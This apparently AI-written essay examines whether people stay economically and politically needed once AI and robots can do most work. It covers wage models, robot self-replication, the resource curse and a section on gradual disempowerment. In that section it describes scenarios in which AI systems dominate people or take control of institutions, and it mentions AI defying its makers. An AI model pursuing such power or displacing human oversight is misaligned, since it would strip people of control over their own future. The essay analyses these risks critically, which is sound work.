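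The personal computers of 2000 did roughly a billion calculations a second, so the millionfold improvement that Joy expected by 2030 meant about 10¹⁵ a second. A single Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, reaches that speed at the low precision that AI uses, although it costs as much as a car. Joy was too cautious about the hardware, and 2030 still looks like a reasonable date for the mind of his intelligent robot. By then a robot may well be able to hold a conversation, plan its day and do simple factory jobs, but it is much less certain that it could rewire an old house.

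### Machines that make machines

A robot that could rewire a house would still have to reproduce to start a robot species. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to do this. His design combined a constructor, which could build any machine from a description, with a copier for descriptions and a controller that ran the two in turn. Given a description of the whole design, the constructor builds a second machine, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine. A description that had to contain a complete description of itself would never end, so von Neumann's design uses the same description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a thing to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

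Von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could copy itself, but he assumed an unlimited supply of finished parts. Real machines would have to make the parts, the tools that make the parts, and the electricity. Machines reach industrial closure when they can make and repair everything they depend on without human labor. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a factory on the moon that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself in a year, but the group considered bringing the most difficult components, such as electronics, from Earth.

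Human labor limits the size of even an almost completely automated economy, and the limit disappears only at closure, when people need to do none of the work. Suppose people must still do a fraction *f* of all the work, and can supply *N* hours of it. The economy can then use at most *N*/*f* hours of work in total, which is ten times what people could do alone if *f* is 10 percent, and a hundred times if *f* is 1 percent.

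Making advanced chips still depends on human work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists the tasks robots would have to take over: mining the raw materials, transporting them, and building and operating the factories. One of those materials is exceptionally pure quartz, which is used to make the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Much of it comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When a hurricane flooded the town in September 2024, the mines stopped, and people had to clear the roads and restore the power.

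The silicon then goes to a chip plant, where machines from the Dutch company ASML print the finest patterns. Each has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers and takes specialists months to install. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the silicon from machine to machine, and software controls nearly every step, so the plant is among the most automated workplaces in the world. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. They replace worn parts, trace faults and improve the process. In 2023 TSMC postponed opening its first plant in Arizona by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

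The finished chips need data centers, which need power stations, copper and people who repair power lines after storms. Each of these industries also buys from the others, so robots can't run one supply chain without people until they can run most of them. Much of the remaining human labor is manual work that varies from job to job, such as installation and repair, and robots are weakest at this kind of work.

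### How fast robots could build robots

Some researchers think closure could come quickly once AI can do all mental work. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. The paper estimates that better instructions would double workers' output, better-run organizations would triple it and a larger manual workforce would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the third, which relies on nanotechnology that nobody has built, the amount of physical labor might double in days or weeks.

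AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same yearly doubling from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. An automated economy that has machines and buildings worth *K*, and produces goods worth *Y* a year after paying for materials and wear, can double in about 0.7 × *K*/*Y* years by reinvesting everything. Most economies grow slowly because they consume most of what they produce and would need more workers to run more machines. Robots that needed no wages would remove both limits. The researcher behind this estimate says in a Forethought interview, *How Fast is Post-AGI Growth?*, that it allows for heavy regulation and that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

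These estimates assume that robots can do all the physical work, which they can't yet, and that construction is very fast. Denain and Rivière found that a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. An economy that doubled every year would have to build new plants, equip them and bring them to full output within a year, in every industry at once. Even under wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

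A shortage of parts would limit robot production at first. A robot's joints need precision gears called reducers, which trade a motor's speed for force. The world makes about 3 million a year of one essential type, and each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought these gears. Suppliers can make more, because the gears are far easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière thought that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

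Ten million robots would still be few compared with the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. If each robot ran day and night and replaced four people, it would take 900 million to replace them all. Starting from 10 million at the end of 2030 and doubling every year, robots would reach that number in about six and a half years, around 2037. Denain and Rivière's forecast leaves out robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten the timetable after the first few waves. But the calculation assumes a breakthrough in 2027 that may not happen.

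### The bargaining power of people machines still need

Until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, they depend on us, even if they no longer take our orders. This keeps people useful and gives them some bargaining power, as Butler expected. Čapek's robots learned that they needed people only after killing nearly all of them.

If machines still need human labor, how much power that gives people depends partly on how soon a strike would affect the machines. A power grid can fail within days if nobody repairs it. Chips last for years, so a strike at every chip plant would halt production of new machines long before it stopped the ones already running.

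People's bargaining power also depends on how many of them the machines need. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Suppliers would employ many more, but all these workers together might still be a small part of humanity. Whoever controlled the machines could pay them well and ignore everyone else. Being needed also doesn't put the workers in control. In Forethought's first stage, people would do the manual work by following instructions from AI systems. A worker who sees only the next instruction may not know what the work is for or whether there is a reason to refuse.

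## Whether human work will still earn a living

Comparative advantage is the usual reason to think people could still earn a living alongside machines that are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write ten reports or cook five meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person cooks and the robot writes, both gain by trading at any rate between half a report and two reports per meal.

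The principle doesn't settle how much the person earns. If there are enough robots for some to cook too, a meal can't sell for more than two reports, because customers would go to a robot instead. The person then earns the equivalent of four reports an hour and the robot ten. Her wage is 40 percent of a robot's rent, and it falls whenever the rent does. Barnett (2025) pointed out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. Draft horses probably had a comparative advantage over tractors at some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover the cost of their hay. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

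In the passage that Joy quoted, Moravec also expected people in a free market to be outbid for necessities by robot industries, which would also need matter, energy and space. He compared this to the extinction of almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, when mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north.

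Moravec's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the large marsupial-like predators of South America seem to have died out before most of their northern rivals arrived, and about a hundred species of opossum still live there. Moravec also didn't think people were bound to starve, since he proposed tax-funded pensions. But his claim about free markets doesn't depend on the comparison, and economists have since worked out the conditions under which it would be true.

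### What work is worth when compute can replace it

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, modelled an economy with AGI. People or computers can do any kind of work, and the total amount of it is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute used for it and α is the compute that replaces one unit of human work. If people do 100 units of bookkeeping and α is 5, another 50 units of compute raise the total to 110. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that machines use as part of *Q*. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

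Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that such work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

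In his model, machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose people keep nursing for themselves and machines do all the rest. As compute grows, everything else expands while the amount of nursing stays the same, so an extra hour of nursing becomes more and more valuable. Since α is finite, the price of that hour must eventually exceed the cost of the compute that could replace it, and someone will then use compute for nursing. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets the price, as the robots did with meals.

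If all work is bottleneck work, total output tends to

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute and *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone. People and computers have become interchangeable. Someone whose work would take α units of compute to replace adds *A*α to output, and in a competitive market that is her wage. She would do best to choose the job that is hardest for a computer.

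A rough conversion into money shows how uncertain this wage is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 2025, an Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵, rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, replacing a person at those prices would cost $20 to $30 an hour on the low estimate and $2,000 to $3,000 on the high one. AGI might also need much more or much less compute than a brain.

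Some supplementary work might be left to people, but it wouldn't make them rich. If a potter's wage were higher than the cost of the compute that could replace her, someone would replace her. Restrepo expects people to keep such jobs only because so many of them are available to do the work that automating it isn't worth the compute.

### How small labor's share could become

Wages in this model stay positive, but they stop rising with output. As compute grows, nearly all the additional income goes to its owners. The labor share can't be higher than

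*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

If each of eight billion people performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, *H* is 8 × 10²⁵. The ceiling depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's speed is right.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling if a person equals 10¹⁶ | Ceiling if a person equals 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 1% | 50% |
| 8 × 10²⁹ | 0.01% | 1% |

*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but Restrepo's figure is for a single brain. Lichtenberg's version would already put the ceiling close to zero.

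Restrepo's estimate of the world's present compute, 10²¹ operations a second, is now much too low. By January 2026, AI chips alone had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would reach 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second in late 2033 and a hundred times that in early 2038.

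This pace would be very hard to sustain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips need more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent. At that efficiency, 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second would take more than twice as much power as humanity now uses from all sources. Chips will probably become more efficient, but the dates above are still closer to the earliest possible dates than to a forecast. The ceiling also applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work, which they can't yet do. Workers in most rich countries still receive more than half of national income.

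Workers could become much richer even as their share of total income keeps shrinking. In an extension of Restrepo's model, AGI also does scientific research, which makes both compute and people more productive. The equations imply that wages would keep rising with technology, but more slowly than output. For example, if compute grew by 20 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at a certain rate (β = 2 in his notation), wages would grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 30 percent.

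People would also stop being essential to the economy, a loss that wages don't measure. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". People would still have instrumental value, but very little compared with what machines produced.

### Wages before automation is complete

Restrepo's formulas describe where the economy ends up. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied how it might get there and found that wages could collapse before machines can do everything.

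Suppose making one product takes one unit of work on each of 100 tasks. There are 100 workers, who can each do one unit a day, and enough machines to do 1,000 units a day. If the machines can't do any of the tasks, the workers make one product a day and each earns a hundredth of it.

Now suppose machines can do 90 of the tasks. The workers move to the other ten and do ten units of each, so the economy makes ten products a day. This uses only 900 of the 1,000 units of machine work. Since machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, competition drives the rent for machines to zero, and each worker earns a tenth of a product, ten times as much as before.

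If the machines become able to do one more task, the workers have only nine tasks to themselves and can do more than 11 units of each. The machines can't do that many units of each of their own tasks, so some people have to help with them. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra unit of machine work. Output rises from ten products to 11, but the wage drops back to a hundredth of a product, even though no machine can do the remaining nine tasks.

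Real products don't need tasks in such strict proportions, so a real fall would be less sudden. Adding a few more machines would also restore the higher wage, until machines could do the last nine tasks too. But the example shows why neither rising wages nor a list of things machines can't do is good evidence that people's earnings are safe.

Restrepo likewise thinks the path depends on what is scarce. If AI can do most jobs but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers have time to move, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and new abilities arrive in leaps, firms adopt each one at once. People whose jobs AI still can't do may earn large premiums for a while, and those whose last task has just become automatable take a sudden pay cut.

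### When a wage no longer buys food

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in a world without AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce everything the old way. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone's work as well as possible, moving workers into the zone can't increase output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

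The argument is about total wages, so many individuals could still earn less. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation by computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would necessarily help workers. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson which found that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

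A more serious problem is that the zone would need land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. He adds that AGI would help expand the supply of such things, and that landowners would gain as the price of land rose. That gain would do little for people who own no land, which raises Moravec's worry about necessities again.

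If energy were the only scarce input and a machine could do a job on 50 watts, no employer would pay a person more than the price of 50 watts to do it. But a person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so her wage would buy only about half of her food. Even if robots made clothes and furniture almost free, she would still need the other 47 watts to stay alive.

Food also takes up a lot of land. An average hectare of grain supplies enough calories for about 20 people. Solar panels on the same hectare would supply roughly 50 kilowatts on average, enough for 1,000 of these 50-watt machines. If each machine did as much useful work as a person, a company running them could pay far more for the field than the farmer's customers could.

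Present hardware needs far more than 50 watts to do everything a person does. On the low estimate, matching a brain would take ten H100-equivalents at about 670 watts each. The total of 6,700 watts is about 70 times what a person gets from food. If efficiency doubled every two years, reaching 50 watts would take about 14 years. However, few jobs use everything a brain can do. A language model can already translate a page with much less energy than a translator gets from food while doing the same work.

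Barnett presented a more general version of the argument. In a standard model of production, output is

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ

where *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* (used differently from Restrepo's) is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. AGI that can do any job works like an enormous increase in *L*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, ten times as much labor with the same capital cuts the wage by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage stays the same.

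But some inputs, such as land, can't grow along with labor and capital. If land accounts for a tenth of production, so that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, then multiplying both labor and capital by ten cuts the wage by about 20 percent. Multiplying both by a million cuts it by about 75 percent. A fourfold improvement in technology would offset that larger cut, so in this version of the model a shortage of land reduces wages only slowly. Wages would fall much faster if land or energy were harder to replace with other inputs than the formula assumes.

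Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, when innovation outpaced population growth. But he expects them to fall eventually because technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, he expects more workers competing for the same land and energy to push wages down again, as happened before the Industrial Revolution.

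In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and the shortage of workers brought wages back up. If machines can do the same work, the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of running a machine, and wages can stay below what a person needs to live.

Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are his own guesses. The long-run argument alone can't justify them, since it depends on limits to technology that he considers far off. The 2045 estimate depends more on machines multiplying faster than the factories and roads they need. He also allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and a period when nobody trusts AI with important decisions.

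Low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people can have other income, for example from investments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that such income will make most people much better off. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this prediction. Whether it comes true depends on who owns the machines and what governments do.

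### Work that only people can do

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute could replace every kind of work. They argue that sport appeals to people because human beings struggle and achieve something, so no amount of compute can stand in for an athlete. Restrepo had anticipated this kind of objection, and thinks enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist with all the skills of the world's best, perfect knowledge of the patient and no fatigue. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead, and doubts even more that parents would refuse a sick child a better AI doctor for the sake of the human touch.

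He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but he is less convincing about sport. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, and people still watch humans play. Other services may fall in between. The interviewer in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) suggested to the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell that a "relational sector" might remain scarce, where customers would pay partly to have a person provide the service.

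Demand for such services could support high wages even if the labor share became very small. If output grew a hundredfold and people spent 5 percent of their income on services that only humans can provide, the workers would share five times today's entire output, or roughly eight times what all workers earn now. Thompson and colleagues point out that people shift their spending toward healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, whereas Restrepo assumes that the pattern of demand stays the same as the economy grows.

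But the income has to reach people who want these services. If a company spends all its profits on more data centers, none of that money goes to concert tickets. The money may also go to very few workers, as in chess, where millions of fans can watch the same player on a screen and most good players can't earn a living from the game.

Thompson and colleagues add that some people want to work for its own sake, to be creative or to keep learning. These motives would give people a reason to work even when machines were better at the job, but they wouldn't raise pay. They might lower it, since someone who enjoys a job may do it for very little.

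Physical work offers another possible exception. Bara showed that labor keeps a fixed share of income if there is some essential physical task that no amount of compute can do. He assumes that output is

*Y* = *X*₁¹⁻ᵝ *X*₂ᵝ

where *X*₁ is mental work, *X*₂ is physical work and β is the importance of the physical part. If only people can do the physical part, their share stays at β, however much compute there is. With β at one half, workers would receive half of a growing total indefinitely. If the two kinds of work were harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, the workers' share would be even larger, as in the example with 100 tasks, where scarce workers received everything.

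If replacing people is possible but very expensive, as seems more likely, their share eventually falls to zero. In Bara's numerical example this takes about 92 years, with compute growing by about 22 percent a year. But he treats an estimate of the world's AI compute per second as the yearly total, which makes his figure about 30 million times too small, and he assumes a workforce of only half a million. With the right amount of compute and a workforce of 3.6 billion, the same calculation gives about 50 years, or nine if compute tripled every year. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the robots.

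Compute may not keep growing that fast. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. If chips stop getting much better, more compute will require buying proportionally more chips, and automating many jobs could remain too expensive for a long time. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

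Their example of a task that needed far too much compute is now out of date. In October 2025 they reported that the best AI scored 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, compared with 62 percent for the average person. By early 2026 leading systems had passed the human average. Compute has also kept growing quickly so far. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Companies can keep buying more chips even when chips improve slowly, but only as long as they can get enough money and electricity.

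Thompson and colleagues' point about scarce inputs holds up better, but scarcity protects workers less than it may seem. If rare minerals or energy hold back the growth of compute, machines will take over jobs more slowly. But once machines can do those jobs, people will have to compete with them for the same scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to keep workers' pay below what they add to output. In that case, the wage formulas above would overstate pay, because they all assume competitive markets.

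### The labor market in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* By late 2026 there was some evidence of trouble for young workers but little sign of job losses on that scale.

Most American firms still don't use AI. The share that do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, no more than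 the year before. Companies may be using AI before they have learned how to profit from it, as factory owners did with electricity.

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In August 2026, they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs, but they found no widespread displacement. Part of the gap may come from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI destroyed.

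Young programmers would have been hurt even without ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, technology companies stopped hiring after taking on too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. In the first version of their study, in 2025, the Stanford researchers still found a gap when they left out technology companies and computer jobs, and when they compared workers within the same firm. These other causes are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but other differences between exposed and unexposed jobs could still contribute to it. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Their study covered workers of all ages, so it could have missed a loss confined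 to beginners, and it predates the most capable AI agents.

Some workers whom machines can't yet replace are doing well. Construction workers on American data centers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit that Lichtenberg cites. He thinks this strongly resembles the temporary premiums in Restrepo's model. But a building boom would raise electricians' pay whether or not AI was taking over other people's jobs.

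If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, output per worker should be rising quickly. In the United States it grew by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. Programmers use AI more than almost anyone else. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads. Writing code was apparently not what held most projects back. For now, it is still mostly people who decide what is worth building, check that it works and find users for it.

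## Whether people who are not needed would be provided for

If human work stops paying, most people will need another source of income. If the machines have human owners and do what those owners want, a few people would have enormous incomes, while most would own too little to live on and would depend on the owners or on governments. How well these dependent people would live depends partly on why governments support anyone now.

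### Why rulers have needed their people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, because educated people earn more. If its revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, a school is only an expense. Drago and Laine expect governments to cut such spending, and think a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind its rivals.

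Historians and political scientists have found some support for this view. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Scheve and Stasavage also found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that stayed out. They think governments that conscripted the poor had to make the rich contribute too. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war.

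The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson stress the threat of revolution instead. In their account, nineteenth-century elites could have calmed a crowd by promising it money, then broken the promise once everyone went home. Giving people the vote made the promise much harder to break. If this is right, people should secure legal rights while they can still strike or revolt, because machines that can work and fight would make both threats much weaker.

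But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, while Prussia conscripted poor men and gave the rich far more voting power. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and no one lost the vote as a result. Public social spending in rich countries has since grown, from about 15 percent of national output in 1980 to about 21 percent in 2024. So being needed as soldiers may have helped people win rights that they could keep once they were no longer needed to fight. Governments still needed their taxes, though, so we can't tell from this record what happens when people are needed neither as soldiers nor as taxpayers.

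### What oil money has done to governments

Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil or minerals and need little from their citizens. Such countries tend to do badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, because it could replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs and, unlike oil or minerals, would not run out.

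Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear, since Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion and used welfare to win people over. Drago and Laine argue that a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear.

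Supporters of the comparison with oil sometimes overstate it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Researchers also dispute the general pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross answered that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to receive most of the profits. If they are right, oil wealth harms democracy mainly when rulers control it directly.

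Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It put the profits into a public fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is therefore a closer precedent than Equatorial Guinea for democracies with large AI companies. The precedent does not apply to countries without such companies, whose governments would lose the taxes they now collect from workers and have no AI profits to replace them.

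Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is less certain of the outcome than Drago and Laine. He thinks AI could bring great abundance and freedom, and considers the collapse of democratic institutions under concentrated wealth an unlikely but very serious risk. The evidence from oil fits this view better than it fits a prediction that neglect is normal.

### Gradual disempowerment

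Drago and Laine worry mainly about what the powerful would do to everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five coauthors, argues that even the powerful could lose control, without any AI system trying to seize it. It points out that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because all three need people to run. The second kind of influence would disappear as machines took over the work.

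Companies now make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If machines do the work, people have less to spend, and a growing share of trade takes place between companies that run on AI. A firm whose decisions are made by people loses business to faster competitors, so even an owner who would like to keep people in charge has a reason to hand the decisions to AI.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. A belief that made its followers stop working or having children would tend to die out with them. When AI systems write most of what people read and talk to one another, an idea can spread widely without being good for the people who hold it.

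A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its laws, and they can refuse. Soldiers have sometimes ended a regime by refusing to fire on a crowd. AI officials and police would remove this safeguard. They might also make the law so complicated that citizens could no longer understand it, let alone object to it.

Kulveit and his coauthors think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose more in the others. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, a government that depends on their taxes has reason to favor them, and people who grow up with AI advisers and companions may see nothing wrong with that favoritism. Voters would normally use the state to correct the economy, but this fails if the state is also becoming independent of them. Making the government strong enough to control the AI companies would also make it harder for citizens to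 hold in check.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. If people go from controlling all 100 units of resources to controlling 200 out of 10,000, they are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen to 2 percent. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get enough to meet their needs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a fictional example in which solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve. By then, robots have gained legal rights and outnumber human voters, so people would have had to make several avoidable decisions first.

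*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this account alongside three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the main role in deciding humanity's future. People who are well fed but decide nothing important are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, so losing it for a decade would not be enough.

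The main criticism is that somebody has to own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a reader who admired much of the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Power would then be concentrated in a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. Truthful AI advisers would alert the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies to the danger, and these leaders, who number only a few dozen, would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power to AI that does what its makers intended is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that defies its makers' intentions.

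Kulveit replied that people can keep power formally after losing it in practice. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. The objection is fair, and it suggests that today's powerful people would also notice and resist. But whether a few owners or nobody in particular is in charge makes little difference to everyone else's livelihood, except that owners can at least be persuaded.

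*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the theory by arguing that the decline begins in culture, because people use the values they learn from it to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, but the evidence is mixed. When researchers gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed before the 2020 US election, the users' political polarization did not measurably change in three months, although a trial that short could not have detected effects that take decades.

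*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments might not respond to the slow loss of people's economic role because each visible crisis draws attention away from it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, but the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. These risks to individual users are still far from a society losing control of its institutions. The study connects them to gradual disempowerment by predicting that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI-assisted work reflected human values less well.

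*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is sound, because people losing their incomes might interrupt that progress by electing governments that restrict AI. They are most able to do so early on, when the losses are still small and easy to ignore.

### What it would cost to support everyone

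Optimists can accept that governments and owners would no longer need most people, and reply that supporting them would be extremely cheap. If *N* people each receive an income *b*, the share of total output *Y* that they need is

*s* = *bN* / *Y*

World output was about $117 trillion in 2025, or roughly $14,000 for each of 8.2 billion people. The table shows what share of a larger economy would be needed to give everyone $14,000 a year, or a more comfortable $50,000, at today's prices.

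| World output | Share needed for $14,000 each | Share needed for $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | 100% | 350% |
| 10 times as large | 10% | 35% |
| 100 times as large | 1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% | 0.35% |

An economy that grew by 30 percent a year would become 100 times as large in about 18 years, compared with more than 150 years at 3 percent.

Competition for land and energy could raise prices, so the amount of land needed to feed people also matters. If a hectare of grain feeds 20 people, feeding everyone takes about 410 million hectares, or about 3 percent of the Earth's land. Solar panels on that land could supply about 20 trillion watts, roughly what humanity uses now. An economy that used 100 times as much power would give up about 1 percent of its supply by using the land for grain instead.

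At that price, competition would not force anyone to abandon people. Suppose one country spends 1 percent of its output on them and a rival reinvests all of its own. By the time the rival has doubled in size ten times, the generous country is only about 7 percent smaller. Support also would not require every owner to be generous. In an economy 300 times as large as today's, the owners of 1 percent of it could give everyone $14,000 by donating a third of their income.

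People would also start with considerable power. In democracies they already have votes and pension rights and are protected by welfare laws, and many own some shares. Someone would have to take these away, and most people can still resist this until work disappears.

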